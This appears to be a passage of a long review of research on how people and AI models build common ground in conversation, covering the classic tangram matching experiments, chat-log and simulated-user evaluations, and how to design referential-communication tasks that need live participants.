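# Measuring common ground between people and AI models with live human participants

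## What common ground is and how people build it

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners in a conversation share and know they share. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people build it, often by giving two people a small task they can finish only by talking to each other. Researchers now give the same kind of task to a person and an AI model, and compare the results with the older findings about human pairs.

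Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, recorded one such pair at Stanford University. Two students sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of cards, each showing an abstract black shape. One student, the director, had to tell the other, the matcher, which card went where. The director described one shape as "the person standing on one leg with the tail", and the matcher said okay. Apparently not satisfied, the director added that it looked like an ice skater, and the matcher said, "Yeah, okay." The pair went through the cards several times, and in every later round the director called that shape an ice skater.

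After the second okay, each student knew the name, knew that the other knew it, and could count on that the next time the card came up. This shared knowledge is common ground. The students built it through the director's second attempt and the matcher's two okays. This process is called grounding, in which partners jointly establish that one has understood the other well enough for the purpose at hand.

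*Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) gives an exact definition that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. To treat a proposition p as common ground with B, A must know, believe or assume that condition i holds. Condition i is that both partners know, believe or assume both p and i itself. The condition refers to itself on purpose. A rival definition requires an endless series (A knows that B knows that A knows, and so on), which Clark and Bangerter reject as a psychological account. Both definitions rule out one-sided knowledge. If the director had seen a note on which the matcher had written "ice skater", the director would know the matcher's word, but the matcher would be unaware of this and have no reason to rely on it. An AI model that has read a user's old messages without the user's knowledge is in much the same position.

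Some common ground comes from belonging to the same community. Two strangers who discover that they both work at the University of Illinois can at once refer to "the stadium". Clark and Bangerter call this communal common ground. Personal common ground comes from what two people have said, seen and done together. A language model presumably has much of the communal kind from its training text, so testing the personal kind is more informative.

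Computer scientists also use "grounding" to mean linking words to perceptions, as when a vision system connects the word "basket" with part of an image. In *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) distinguish this from collaborative grounding, and regard accurate links to sensor data as neither necessary nor sufficient for saying that a system means something by its words. People also see and remember imperfectly, and they cope by negotiating. Benotti and Blackburn also stress that grounding involves commitment, so once partners have grounded a belief, neither can drop it without further negotiation. A model could therefore recognise every shape on the cards and still ground badly, for instance by renaming the skater without warning.

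### How partners accept what they hear

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people build common ground turn by turn. In one recorded example, Alan asks Barbara, stumbling a little, whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says yeah, and Barbara says no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan uttered the question in his first turn but had not yet managed to ask it, because Barbara had not understood him.

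They divide every contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase and an acceptance phase. In the presentation phase, A offers B an utterance, assuming that if B responds with strong enough evidence, A can believe that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, assuming that A will notice it and believe that B has understood. When A stops speaking, B may have noticed nothing, noticed only that A said something, heard the words correctly, or understood them. Barbara had understood the first part of the question but only heard the end, so she asked about it. Her query was itself a presentation, which Alan accepted with his "yeah", and contributions often nest in this way.

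Barbara's query is negative evidence, a sign of trouble. Many accounts of language assume that speakers watch only for such signs and otherwise take understanding for granted. Clark and Brennan think people want more evidence than that, because a speaker who relied only on the absence of trouble would often assume understanding with little justification. So listeners nod, say "uh huh" or visibly keep paying attention. A relevant next turn is perhaps the most informative evidence, because an answer shows how the listener took the question. When Miss Dimple asks Chico Marx where she can get a hold of him and he replies that he is very ticklish, she knows what to repair. The next turn also keeps the process from going on forever. If every "uh huh" needed another in return, the conversation would never advance, but by answering a question the listener both accepts it and moves the conversation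 forward.

None of this evidence is conclusive. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who lets the conversation continue may have misunderstood without noticing, or may be pretending to understand.

Partners aim for sufficient rather than perfect understanding. They try to meet what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". How much evidence of understanding they need depends on the purpose. In a study of British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the operator's number back word for word more than 70% of the time, which people don't usually do with gossip. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes two people arranging to meet at a restaurant. They need less evidence if one of them will be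 at the bar anyway and the other's punctuality hardly matters. Partners can also have different criteria. A father teaching a game to a five-year-old may keep checking that the child understands long after the child feels sure.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed that partners in a conversation follow a principle of least collaborative effort: they try to minimise the work that both of them do, from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance. Older theories held that a speaker works alone to find the shortest expression that will pick out the right object. The principle explains much untidy speech. A director who is unsure of a description says it with a rising tone, "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and leaves the matcher to confirm or correct it. Someone who gets as far as "That tree has, uh, uh" lets the other person supply "tentworms". In both cases, asking for help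 takes the pair less effort than it would take the speaker to perfect the phrase alone. The effort involved also depends on the medium, since an "okay" is harder to type than to say.

### What the matching experiments found

Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer devised the original task in the 1960s. As Clark and Bangerter recount it, people repeatedly described the same hard-to-name drawings so that a partner could put them in order, and the descriptions shrank. "The upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "the inverted martini glass" and finally "the martini". In the 1966 experiment, some speakers had a partner who could say "uh-huh" or "which one?", while others talked into a tape recorder for a future listener. The average description fell from ten words to two with a responsive partner but did not shorten with the tape recorder. Both groups saw the drawings repeatedly, so familiarity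 with them cannot explain the difference.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs let both partners talk freely. Eight pairs of students arranged twelve tangram figures, shapes made from the seven pieces of a Chinese puzzle, in six rounds that took about 25 minutes altogether. After each round they learned which cards they had misplaced, though the error rate was only 2%. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

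The fall in turns matters as much as the fall in words, because it shows that the partners no longer had to do as much work together. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted how often a pair needed only a basic exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher accepts, and how often they needed more.

| Percentage of figure placements | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
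|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic exchange | 18 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| Matcher asks for more description | 36 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Matcher adds a detail for the director to confirm | 37 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| More checking after one partner has accepted | 35 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Directors might also have used fewer words because each card they placed left fewer to choose from. The last card in a round needs hardly any description because it is the only one left. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. In the sixth round, the saving was only 0.4 words per position, even though placing a card narrowed the choice just as much. By then the pairs were relying on names they had already accepted, and the other cards left on the table made little difference.

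The average varied by figure, from 9.7 words per round for the easiest to 26.5 for the hardest, so comparing pairs is fair only if their objects are equally hard to describe. Individual pairs can also improve more sharply than the average. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, quote a pair who needed 54 words and six turns for a figure in the first round, 11 words and two turns in the third, and four words and two turns in the sixth.

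In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark gave the name "conceptual pact" to a temporary agreement between two particular partners about how to describe an object. A pact is narrower than a convention, which a whole community shares. For example, any English speaker can expect any other to know what "dog" means. A pact also involves more than lexical entrainment, the partners' reuse of each other's words for the same object, which can happen without any agreement.

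Clark and Bangerter describe an experiment in which one group worked with twelve pictures that included three shoes, so they had to say something like "the dress shoe" to pick out the right one. A second group had only that shoe in the set and called it "the shoe". After a few rounds, the first group received a set with only one shoe. Most of them kept saying "the dress shoe", although "the shoe" would have been enough, and the more firmly they had established the longer name, the longer they kept using it. With a new partner, they tended to drop the extra word, because it came from a history that the new partner did not share.

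Two people can form a pact without seeing a figure the same way. One of the tangram pairs never agreed on what a certain figure looked like, and the director ended up calling it "your monk and my machine-gun". Each partner knew the other's description and could use it.

### Whether partners need to model each other's minds

On Clark's account, speakers keep track of what their particular partner has accepted. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, think that most conversation relies on a process that takes less mental effort. They call two partners aligned when both have the same mental representation at some level, whether of words, grammar or the situation they are discussing. Partners become aligned through priming, in which hearing an expression activates a representation in the listener, who then becomes more likely to produce something that uses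 it. This happens more or less automatically, and alignment at one level encourages alignment at the others, so partners who pick up each other's words also tend to develop the same understanding of the situation.

Pickering and Garrod draw on a maze game in which two players saw the same maze on separate screens and had to tell each other where they were. Some pairs came to describe shapes ("upside down T shape"), others paths or distances from a corner. Partners ended up with the same scheme, usually without discussing which to use. Partners also tend to reuse each other's grammar. In another experiment, one of the two speakers secretly followed a script. After hearing this speaker say "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber", the other tended to use the same sentence structure in their next description, especially when both descriptions used the same verb.

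They also argue that a speaker who kept a separate model of the listener's view would need one representation for talking and another for understanding, which would be very inefficient if the two were nearly identical. On their account, people model the listener's view only when the simple mechanisms fail. Garrod and Pickering (2004), in *Why is conversation so easy?*, use automatic alignment to explain why people find conversation easier than making or following a speech, when traditional theories would suggest the reverse.

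Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, objected that the priming account ignores the flexible way people adapt to particular partners. Tanenhaus (2004) wanted models that include the separate and joint commitments of speaker and hearer, which priming does not supply. *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004) argues for processes that are less automatic than priming but not fully deliberate. Pickering and Garrod replied in *The interactive-alignment model*, where they continued to argue that modelling the other person plays a minimal role.

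Both sides accept that people can model a partner, but they disagree about how often people need to. Priming explains well why partners repeat each other's words, but it explains poorly why they stop. If priming were the only mechanism, someone who had said "the dress shoe" round after round would also say it to the next partner, whoever that was. A defender of simple mechanisms could answer that the old partner's face or voice was a memory cue, and that the word came to mind less easily without it. That is possible, and it would mean that a speaker who changes an object's name for a new partner has not necessarily reasoned about what the newcomer knows. The speakers with the tape recorder are harder to explain this way, because they could draw on their own earlier descriptions and still did not shorten them.

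The two views lead to different tests of an AI model. Followers of Pickering and Garrod would look for convergence, meaning that the person and the model come to use the same words in the same sense and act on the same picture of the task. Shared vocabulary alone would not be enough, because two people can both talk about John and have different Johns in mind. Followers of Clark would look at how the model deals with the particular person it is talking to. They would check whether it asks when a description is unclear, shows what it has understood in a form the person can check, keeps to an agreed name, and returns to a fuller description for someone who never agreed to that name.

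A language model usually generates its replies from a text that includes what its partner has already said, so it can reuse a short name like "the ice skater" by copying. Switching to a new partner who has seen none of that text shows whether the model is only copying. A model that only copies will keep using the short name, but one that tracks who agreed to what should describe the figure again from the beginning.

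## Deciding whether live human participants are needed

Live sessions are slow, and a researcher who changes the model or its prompt has to recruit new people and start again. Many researchers therefore study records of past conversations, ask a model to follow a transcript of other people talking, or have a second language model play the user. Each of these methods leaves out some part of grounding, which limits what a researcher can conclude.

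### Chat logs and fixed transcripts

Existing conversations are the cheapest material. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons, and appeals for charity donations. One party in each conversation was the expert. For each of the expert's turns, the team gave a model the conversation so far and told it to write that turn as the expert. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model versions for three grounding acts: asking for clarification, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what the other person had said.

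GPT-3.5's turns were 77.5% less likely than the human experts' turns to contain one of these acts. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28% of their turns. The model did so in 11% and never asked for clarification. Cohen's kappa was used to measure whether the model's grounding acts came at the same points as the human's, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Two people scored a little under 0.4 on average, so human supporters often differ about when to ask. For follow-up questions, the model scored 0.12.

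To find the cause, the team trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and repeated the test at ten points during each stage of training. Training on example answers did not change agreement with people. Preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that raters favour, lowered agreement for all three acts. The preference data may explain this, since 18.4% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the favoured ones. Prompting only partly solved the problem. When the team told GPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge feelings, follow-up questions rose to 42% of its turns, far above the human rate. Agreement on where to ask them rose to 0.26, still below the 0.36 between people, and the few clarification requests were placed slightly worse than chance.

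GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the method is still useful because the person and the model respond to exactly the same conversation. Its weakness is that nobody answers the model, since the transcript continues after each turn with what the human expert said. The test can show that a model guessed where a person would have asked, but not whether the guess was right or whether a question would have helped.

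In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed logs of about 55,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. In the two AI logs, the models asked for clarification a third as often as people did (2% of turns against 6%) and made follow-up requests about a sixteenth as often.

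Those ratios compare the models with the users in the same conversations, who have a different job from the assistant. In MultiWOZ, the people playing the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so the clarification ratio is weak evidence that models ask less than a human assistant would. The follow-up ratio is stronger evidence, since MultiWOZ users made only 1.7 times as many follow-up requests as the human assistants. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants. Users of the AI systems corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ. All these comparisons are rough because the tasks differ between the collections.

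RIFTS is a benchmark of 1,740 prompts from the WildChat logs. To build it, the team trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict what a user would do next from the user's message, without seeing the reply. The user could build on the answer, correct a misunderstanding, clear up an ambiguity, or do none of these. The team kept the prompts whose predictions had come true, then selected those where the model was most confident, in four roughly equal groups. For example, "I need to remove a heart" leads to trouble, while a request to convert one programming data type into another needs no discussion.

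The model being tested writes one reply to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini labels the reply. The model scores a point for asking a follow-up question where the user was likely to build on the answer, for asking for clarification where trouble or ambiguity was likely, and for doing neither where the prompt was clear. Choosing at random would score 33%. The seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%. They were right on 96% of the clear prompts and about 2% of the others. Their low average is mostly because they almost never asked anything, since 139 of the 578 test prompts are clear and a model that never asked would score 24%. Adding an instruction to ask whenever the forecaster predicted trouble raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54%.

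RIFTS is good for detecting a model that always answers immediately. It is much less informative about a model that does ask questions, because a pointless question of the right type gets full credit. The forecaster behind it is also only modestly better than guessing (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), and it was trained on users' reactions to older models. Logs in general also lack a record of what the user had in mind, whereas in the tangram task the experimenter could see which card the matcher had put down.

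### Overhearing a human pair

A model that reads a finished transcript can't ask anyone what they meant. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) describes dialogue systems trained and tested on such transcripts as "structurally overhearers". People find overhearing difficult too. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues recount Michael Schober and Herbert Clark's classic 1989 experiment. Directors and matchers arranged cards as usual, while other participants heard every word and tried to arrange the same cards without speaking. The matchers were nearly perfect, but the overhearers placed about 80% of the cards correctly in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. People who started listening at the third round did worst, at 68–73%, even when they could pause the recording.

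Overhearers had trouble because the director described each card only until the matcher understood, then moved to the next one. An overhearer who was still unsure fell behind, and one who joined late heard "the ice skater" without the longer description that gave the name its meaning. If understanding only required decoding words, matchers and overhearers should have done equally well. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark count the difference among the confirmed predictions of the collaborative theory.

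Wang and colleagues tested AI models as overhearers, using unpublished recordings from 2001 that could not have been in the models' training data. In the recordings, ten pairs of students matched pictures of ten baskets and ten dogs over four rounds each. The matcher's set included three extra pictures, and every matcher placed every card correctly. Seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, received the transcript of each round with a numbered grid of the 13 pictures and had to list the ten targets in order.

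The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged between 46% and 77% accuracy, depending on the round and the objects. The open-weight models never averaged above 43%. Almost no model improved reliably as it read more rounds, and showing GPT-4o and the best open-weight model the correct answers after each round made no significant difference. But splitting the first-round transcript into one description per object raised accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points in three of the four comparisons, so part of the difficulty was keeping track of a long conversation rather than recognising the objects.

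The difference between 77% and 100% doesn't measure the gap between models and people, because the 100% comes from matchers, who could ask questions. Wang and colleagues had no people overhear the same recordings, and Schober and Clark's participants scored 10 to 20 points lower simply because they overheard the conversation instead of taking part. Those participants saw different cards, so subtracting one study's result from the other's won't give a fair figure either. The transcripts also varied. GPT-4o's average on first-round basket conversations differed by 32 points between two of the human pairs.

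Overhearing is still a good first test for a model that will later play the matcher, because every model gets the same descriptions and the experimenter knows the right answers. If a model can't pick out a basket from a description that worked for a person, a live session will mostly measure that weakness. But a poor score shouldn't rule the model out, because a live matcher could recover by asking "the one with two handles?" A good score shows only that the model can follow common ground that two people have built.

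### Simulated users

Unlike a transcript, a user simulator can answer questions. Typically, a researcher gives a language model a goal, such as booking a particular flight, and some private facts, then lets it talk to the AI agent under test. τ-bench, a benchmark for airline and retail customer service, works this way. The agent can look up and change records, and a program checks whether the database ends in the right state.

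Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, in three separate groups that each covered all 165 tasks. The participants read the instructions for a task, played the customer, and then rated the conversation. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The team ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer and gave each a score out of 100, the User-Sim Index:

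USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover style, the amount of information per turn, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is the average score of several features of the customers' messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H). GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and people in 15.3%, so it scores about 48 on politeness. ECE measures whether the agent succeeds equally often with simulated and human customers. The team sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and averaged the difference in success rate across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. Eval measures how close the simulator's ratings of the conversation came to people's ratings.

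The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users, except within OpenAI's GPT series. The simulators wrote longer and more uniform messages than people did, gave more details at once, and rarely expressed anger. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. When something went wrong, a participant might write "This is ridiculous", while GPT-4o more often politely tried another approach.

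As a result, the agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators trained specifically to imitate users gave lower success rates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to difficulty following the role-play instructions.

Simulators also judged the conversations poorly. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than participants did and was more willing to use it again, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was done. The automatic database check disagreed with participants even more. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failed, and failure or only partial success in a third of those it marked as passed. Some of this disagreement arises because the check uses a single pass mark, which can't distinguish, for example,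 a completed booking from a correct refusal. The disagreement also means that the 63.6% is a success rate by the benchmark's own definition.

Zhou and colleagues don't recommend giving up simulators. They advise researchers to:

- check each simulator against human conversations, and use different human conversations for improving it and for evaluating it;
- discourage it from revealing all its information at once;
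- report behaviour, task outcomes and ratings separately, since a simulator can match people on one and not another;
- compare agents broadly in simulation, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same.

The study is limited because its participants were also acting from a script, most of them were English speakers in the United States, and the team counted many behaviours by matching words. Customer service is also quite different from matching pictures. Still, the simulators' tendency to volunteer everything is a particular problem for studying common ground, because it leaves their conversation partner no reason to ask questions.

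Some simulators do much better at passing for people. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned 109 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents into repeatable tasks. Their simulator works from an analysis of what the original programmer wanted and when they stepped in. After each agent turn, it either sends a message or stays silent. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and picked the one they thought had the real user. They chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments (95% confidence interval 40.5–51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so they could not reliably tell the difference.

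This result strongly supports the simulator's realism, though the interval reaches down to 40.5%, which is compatible with a modest ability to spot the simulator. Anchoring the simulator to a real session probably helped, but a researcher starting a new task has no such session. The simulator also can't interrupt the agent, edit files or see the screen. Most importantly, Wu and colleagues did not have live programmers repeat the tasks with the same agents, so they could not check whether the agents would have scored the same with people.

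### Looking human and producing the same scores

In a benchmark, the agent should succeed and fail with a simulated user as it would with a person. An annotator who reads a transcript judges whether the user sounds like a person, which is a different test. A simulated customer that writes in short, grumpy fragments may fool the annotator, but if it gives the booking number in its first message, the benchmark can't show whether the agent would have asked for it. Another simulator might write stiffly but still withhold the information that real customers withhold.

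The two tests can rank simulators in opposite orders. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) describes PPol, a program that writes personas for simulated users, such as an impatient or sceptical customer. The researchers improved it over many generations by scoring how closely the simulated conversations resembled human ones. Annotators judged PPol's users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice the rate for ordinary simulators.

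*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) then compared PPol with other methods, using 483 conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues. People had succeeded in 61% of those conversations. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between that figure and the success rate with each simulator. CUE is the paper's own method, which turns a recorded conversation into instructions for a simulator.

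| Model playing the user | No persona | PPol | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 12 |

The success rate with PPol was further from the human rate than the plain simulator's was in every row. With Gemini, PPol also scored highest of any method on an automatic measure of human-like behaviour, at 0.89 against 0.57 for CUE. That measure favours PPol because PPol's developers optimised it for the same features. But with GPT-5.4 Mini, PPol also did best when a language model tried to tell simulated users from real ones.

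The causes of the failures help explain this. Kantharuban and Mueller sorted failed conversations by whether the user, the agent or the environment was at fault. With Gemini, the share of failures that were the user's fault differed from the human share by 67 points under PPol, but by only 12 points without a persona. It seems that a simulator instructed to be vague or impatient can stray from its own goal, which lowers the agent's score for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

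Even a matching average isn't enough, because the agent could fail on different tasks with a simulator than with people and still average 61%. With Gemini, CUE came within 12 points of the human average, but its agreement with people on which conversations succeeded was only 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Kantharuban and Mueller also did not test whether their simulators would rank several agents in the same order as people do, and the ranking is often what a researcher wants to know.

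Simulators can also be used to train assistants. Chopra and colleagues report that training an agent with PPol's users raised its task success with live people by 23%, so PPol appears useful for training even though it is a poor guide to success rates. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) propose judging simulators by how well the assistants trained with them perform with real users. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator, and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing simulator to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. The figure was 58% when the simulator had learned from real users' messages in WildChat. Separate language models scored the role-play assistant's conversations with its simulated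 partner higher as training went on, but the improvement did not carry over to people.

UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator that had also learned from real users' messages, scored 62.0 in the study by Zhou and colleagues, well below many role-playing models. The two results are compatible because imitating the variety of people's open-ended requests is a different skill from following a detailed script about an airline ticket. A researcher therefore has to validate a simulator for the job it will do rather than rely on one good overall score.

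Suh and colleagues also found that the assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when tested with the simulator based on real messages. They suggest testing assistants with simulators they weren't trained with, as an easy way to get a warning of problems. This seems sensible, but if all the simulators give too much information unprompted, their results will agree and still be wrong.

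### Which claims need people

Live participants are needed when a study claims that people understood the model, shared a name for something with it, or found it easier to work with, because human understanding and effort are part of what the researcher is measuring. They aren't needed if the claim is only about what a model writes in response to a fixed text.

| Claim | Possible first screen | Are people needed? |
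|---|---|---|
| The model rarely asks when a request is unclear | Fixed transcripts or RIFTS | No, unless the claim is that asking would have helped |
| The model can follow a description that worked for a human pair | Overhearing | Only as overhearers, for a fair baseline |
| One model or prompt gets better results with users than another | Several simulators that the researcher has checked against people | Yes, on a sample of easy and hard tasks |
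| A person and the model formed a conceptual pact | Self-play, to find faults in the task | Yes |
| People do less work with one version of the model | Simulators, to find versions that fail outright | Yes |

Researchers have tried self-play, in which two copies of a model do a task together, with the picture-matching game PhotoBook and with mazes. It is useful for checking that the instructions make sense and the software records everything, but it is weaker evidence about people than a validated simulator. The copies have the same training, so one may correctly interpret a description from the other that would confuse a person. Both may also be equally wordy, so self-play may not show that their long messages would bother a person.

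A screening test without live participants is safer for rejecting a model than for approving one. If a model fails with a patient partner who tells it everything, it will probably fail with people too, provided the transcripts show that the model was at fault. Success with the same partner is only weak evidence that the model will succeed with people.

Even rejecting a change because it didn't help simulated users is risky in one case. Suppose a researcher adds a prompt that makes the model check its understanding before acting, and the simulated users do no better with it. They may have stated everything clearly in their first message, so the model had nothing to check. The prompt might still help real people who forget to mention something, so the researcher should try it with a few people before discarding it.

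## Choosing a task that cannot be done without shared understanding

A good task makes understanding each other the only practical way to succeed. If the partners can finish it without building common ground, a live session reveals little about common ground. For example, if a person and a model label the animals in a photo they can both see, they may get every label right, but either could have done it alone.

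### What the task needs

The partners need to start with different information. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), pairs copy a pattern of four puzzle pieces. The director, called the Helper, sees the pattern but not the full set of pieces. The matcher, called the Worker, has 24 pieces but can't see the pattern. The difference also has to be too large to remove with one message, because a partner who received everything at once could do the rest alone. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose messages are much smaller than what each agent can see. Its real-world examples are robots with different sensors, and coding agents that read different files because the whole program is too big for one agent.

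The objects should have no obvious names. If there is only one teapot on the table, "the teapot" works with any partner. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) use pictures of baskets in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. They criticise earlier experiments for using sets of four everyday photos, which were much easier to tell apart and which the models may have seen in training.

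The same objects also need to appear in more than one round. A single round shows how well a director describes a basket to a stranger, but not whether the pair agreed on a name for it. *The PhotoBook Dataset* (Haber, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which two people see different pages of similar photos and chat to find out which ones they have in common. One pair first called a photo "boy with teal shirt and bear with red shirt" and later "teal shirt boy", a change that was visible only because the photo appeared again.

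The tester must be able to check the outcome, and players should rarely reach the right one by luck or copying. The block puzzle is hard to solve by luck because there are 255,024 ways to put 24 different pieces into four places. Luck and copying are more of a problem in PhotoBook. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, had pairs of AI models play it with three photos each, which allows only eight combinations of "common" and "different". In 37% of rounds both players had the same correct answers, so a player could succeed by copying. Out of six points, GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 more in those rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 more. Telling GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses cut its difference to 0.26 points.

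Finally, partners need a chance to ask questions and correct each other. If the matcher has to choose after a single message, an unclear description produces an error, and the tester never learns whether the pair could have cleared up the confusion.

### When a thorough description is enough

A task can look suitable without requiring common ground. Imagine a director and a matcher with the same four vases. Two are tall and two are short, and at each height one vase has one handle and the other has two. The director says "the tall vase with one handle", and the matcher picks it. They can repeat this in every round with perfect accuracy and no questions, and a new matcher could join at any point and do just as well.

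Now suppose the pair earn ten points for each correct choice and lose one for each word. The six-word description earns four points. If the director mentioned in the first round that this vase looks like a teacher with a hand on one hip, "teacher" would earn nine points in the second. A newcomer wouldn't understand it, so a high score depends partly on what the pair have already said. But the director could also say "tall, one-handled", which earns eight points and makes sense to anyone. Deducting points for words works best when the objects are hard to describe briefly.

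The tester could also give the matcher a fifth vase that the director doesn't see, also tall with one handle but leaning slightly. The usual description now fits two vases, and only the matcher can notice, so the matcher has to ask whether the right one leans. A director who always lists every detail might avoid the problem, so the extra vase makes thorough description harder but not impossible. With both changes, the approach that takes the least effort is to clear up the difference once and agree on a short name.

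Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that AI pairs could match tangrams with 99% accuracy while their descriptions shrank only from 58 words to 56. Thorough description doesn't fully explain the accuracy, because the same pairs got only 56% right in the first round. They evidently learned something, but the task gave them no incentive to say less.

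Using extra words takes people time and effort, but Imai and colleagues point out that it takes a model almost none. A tester can discourage long messages by deducting points, limiting words or adding a delay. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that told the AI director its messages would arrive at half a second per character. At that speed, a 300-character description takes two and a half minutes. The prompt also told the director to use one or two words in later rounds, which directly instructs the model to do what the tester hopes to observe. If penalties, limits or delays also apply to questions, partners may guess instead of asking.

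### The main design choices

**Roles.** In the basket task, one partner is the director throughout, so the tester can compare AI directors with AI matchers and see which role the AI has trouble with. But a matcher who only says "got it" doesn't show whether they would use the director's names for the items themselves. Jones and colleagues had partners swap roles after every figure, which shows whether each picks up the other's words. A pair's overall score then combines how well they describe with how well they understand, so the tester has to separate the results by who was directing.

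PhotoBook gives both players the same role, so a tester can see who takes the initiative. But pairs may divide the work very differently. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recorded 18 pairs of people playing Portal 2, a puzzle video game, without assigned roles. In one session, one player spoke for almost 21 minutes and the other for three and a half.

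Free dialogue, unlike a single description, shows who asks questions, who repairs misunderstandings and how the pair accept a name for an object. However, a patient person may make up for a poor AI director by asking many questions, and the accuracy score won't show who did the work. It can also be hard to tell which words refer to which object. PhotoBook players had to describe one photo per message and label it as soon as they agreed. Even so, when a program divided the conversations into segments, a quarter of the segments covered two photos.

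The tangram task of Jones and colleagues allows one description per figure and no reply, which makes the descriptions easy to count and compare. But the task can't show how partners repair misunderstandings, and it penalises directors who would normally start with a short description and add to it if necessary.

After each choice, Jones and colleagues showed both partners the target and the figure the matcher had picked. This feedback let the researchers check whether directors reused descriptions that had worked, but it also introduced a confound, because partners can learn by trial and error. A matcher who hears "the blob", guesses wrong and sees the answer will know which figure it means next time, even though the partners never checked the meaning with each other.

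Without feedback, partners have to discover misunderstandings themselves, as in most conversations. But each partner may also use the same name for a different figure throughout the session, and their messages getting shorter would look like evidence of a conceptual pact. Feedback at the end of each round, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs gave, is a reasonable compromise.

In the basket task, the matcher sees the 12 targets plus some extra baskets, so the matcher can't find the last target by elimination. The original paper gives four extras, while the later study by Zeng and colleagues describes 12 targets in a set of 18. More objects make guessing harder, but they also test eyesight and memory. GPT-4o could not handle four rounds of 12 baskets, so Zeng and colleagues switched to GPT-5.2. Too many objects can also make people quit. In a pilot by Haber and colleagues, players had to label six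 photos per page. Games took about half an hour and many players left, so the researchers reduced the number to three.

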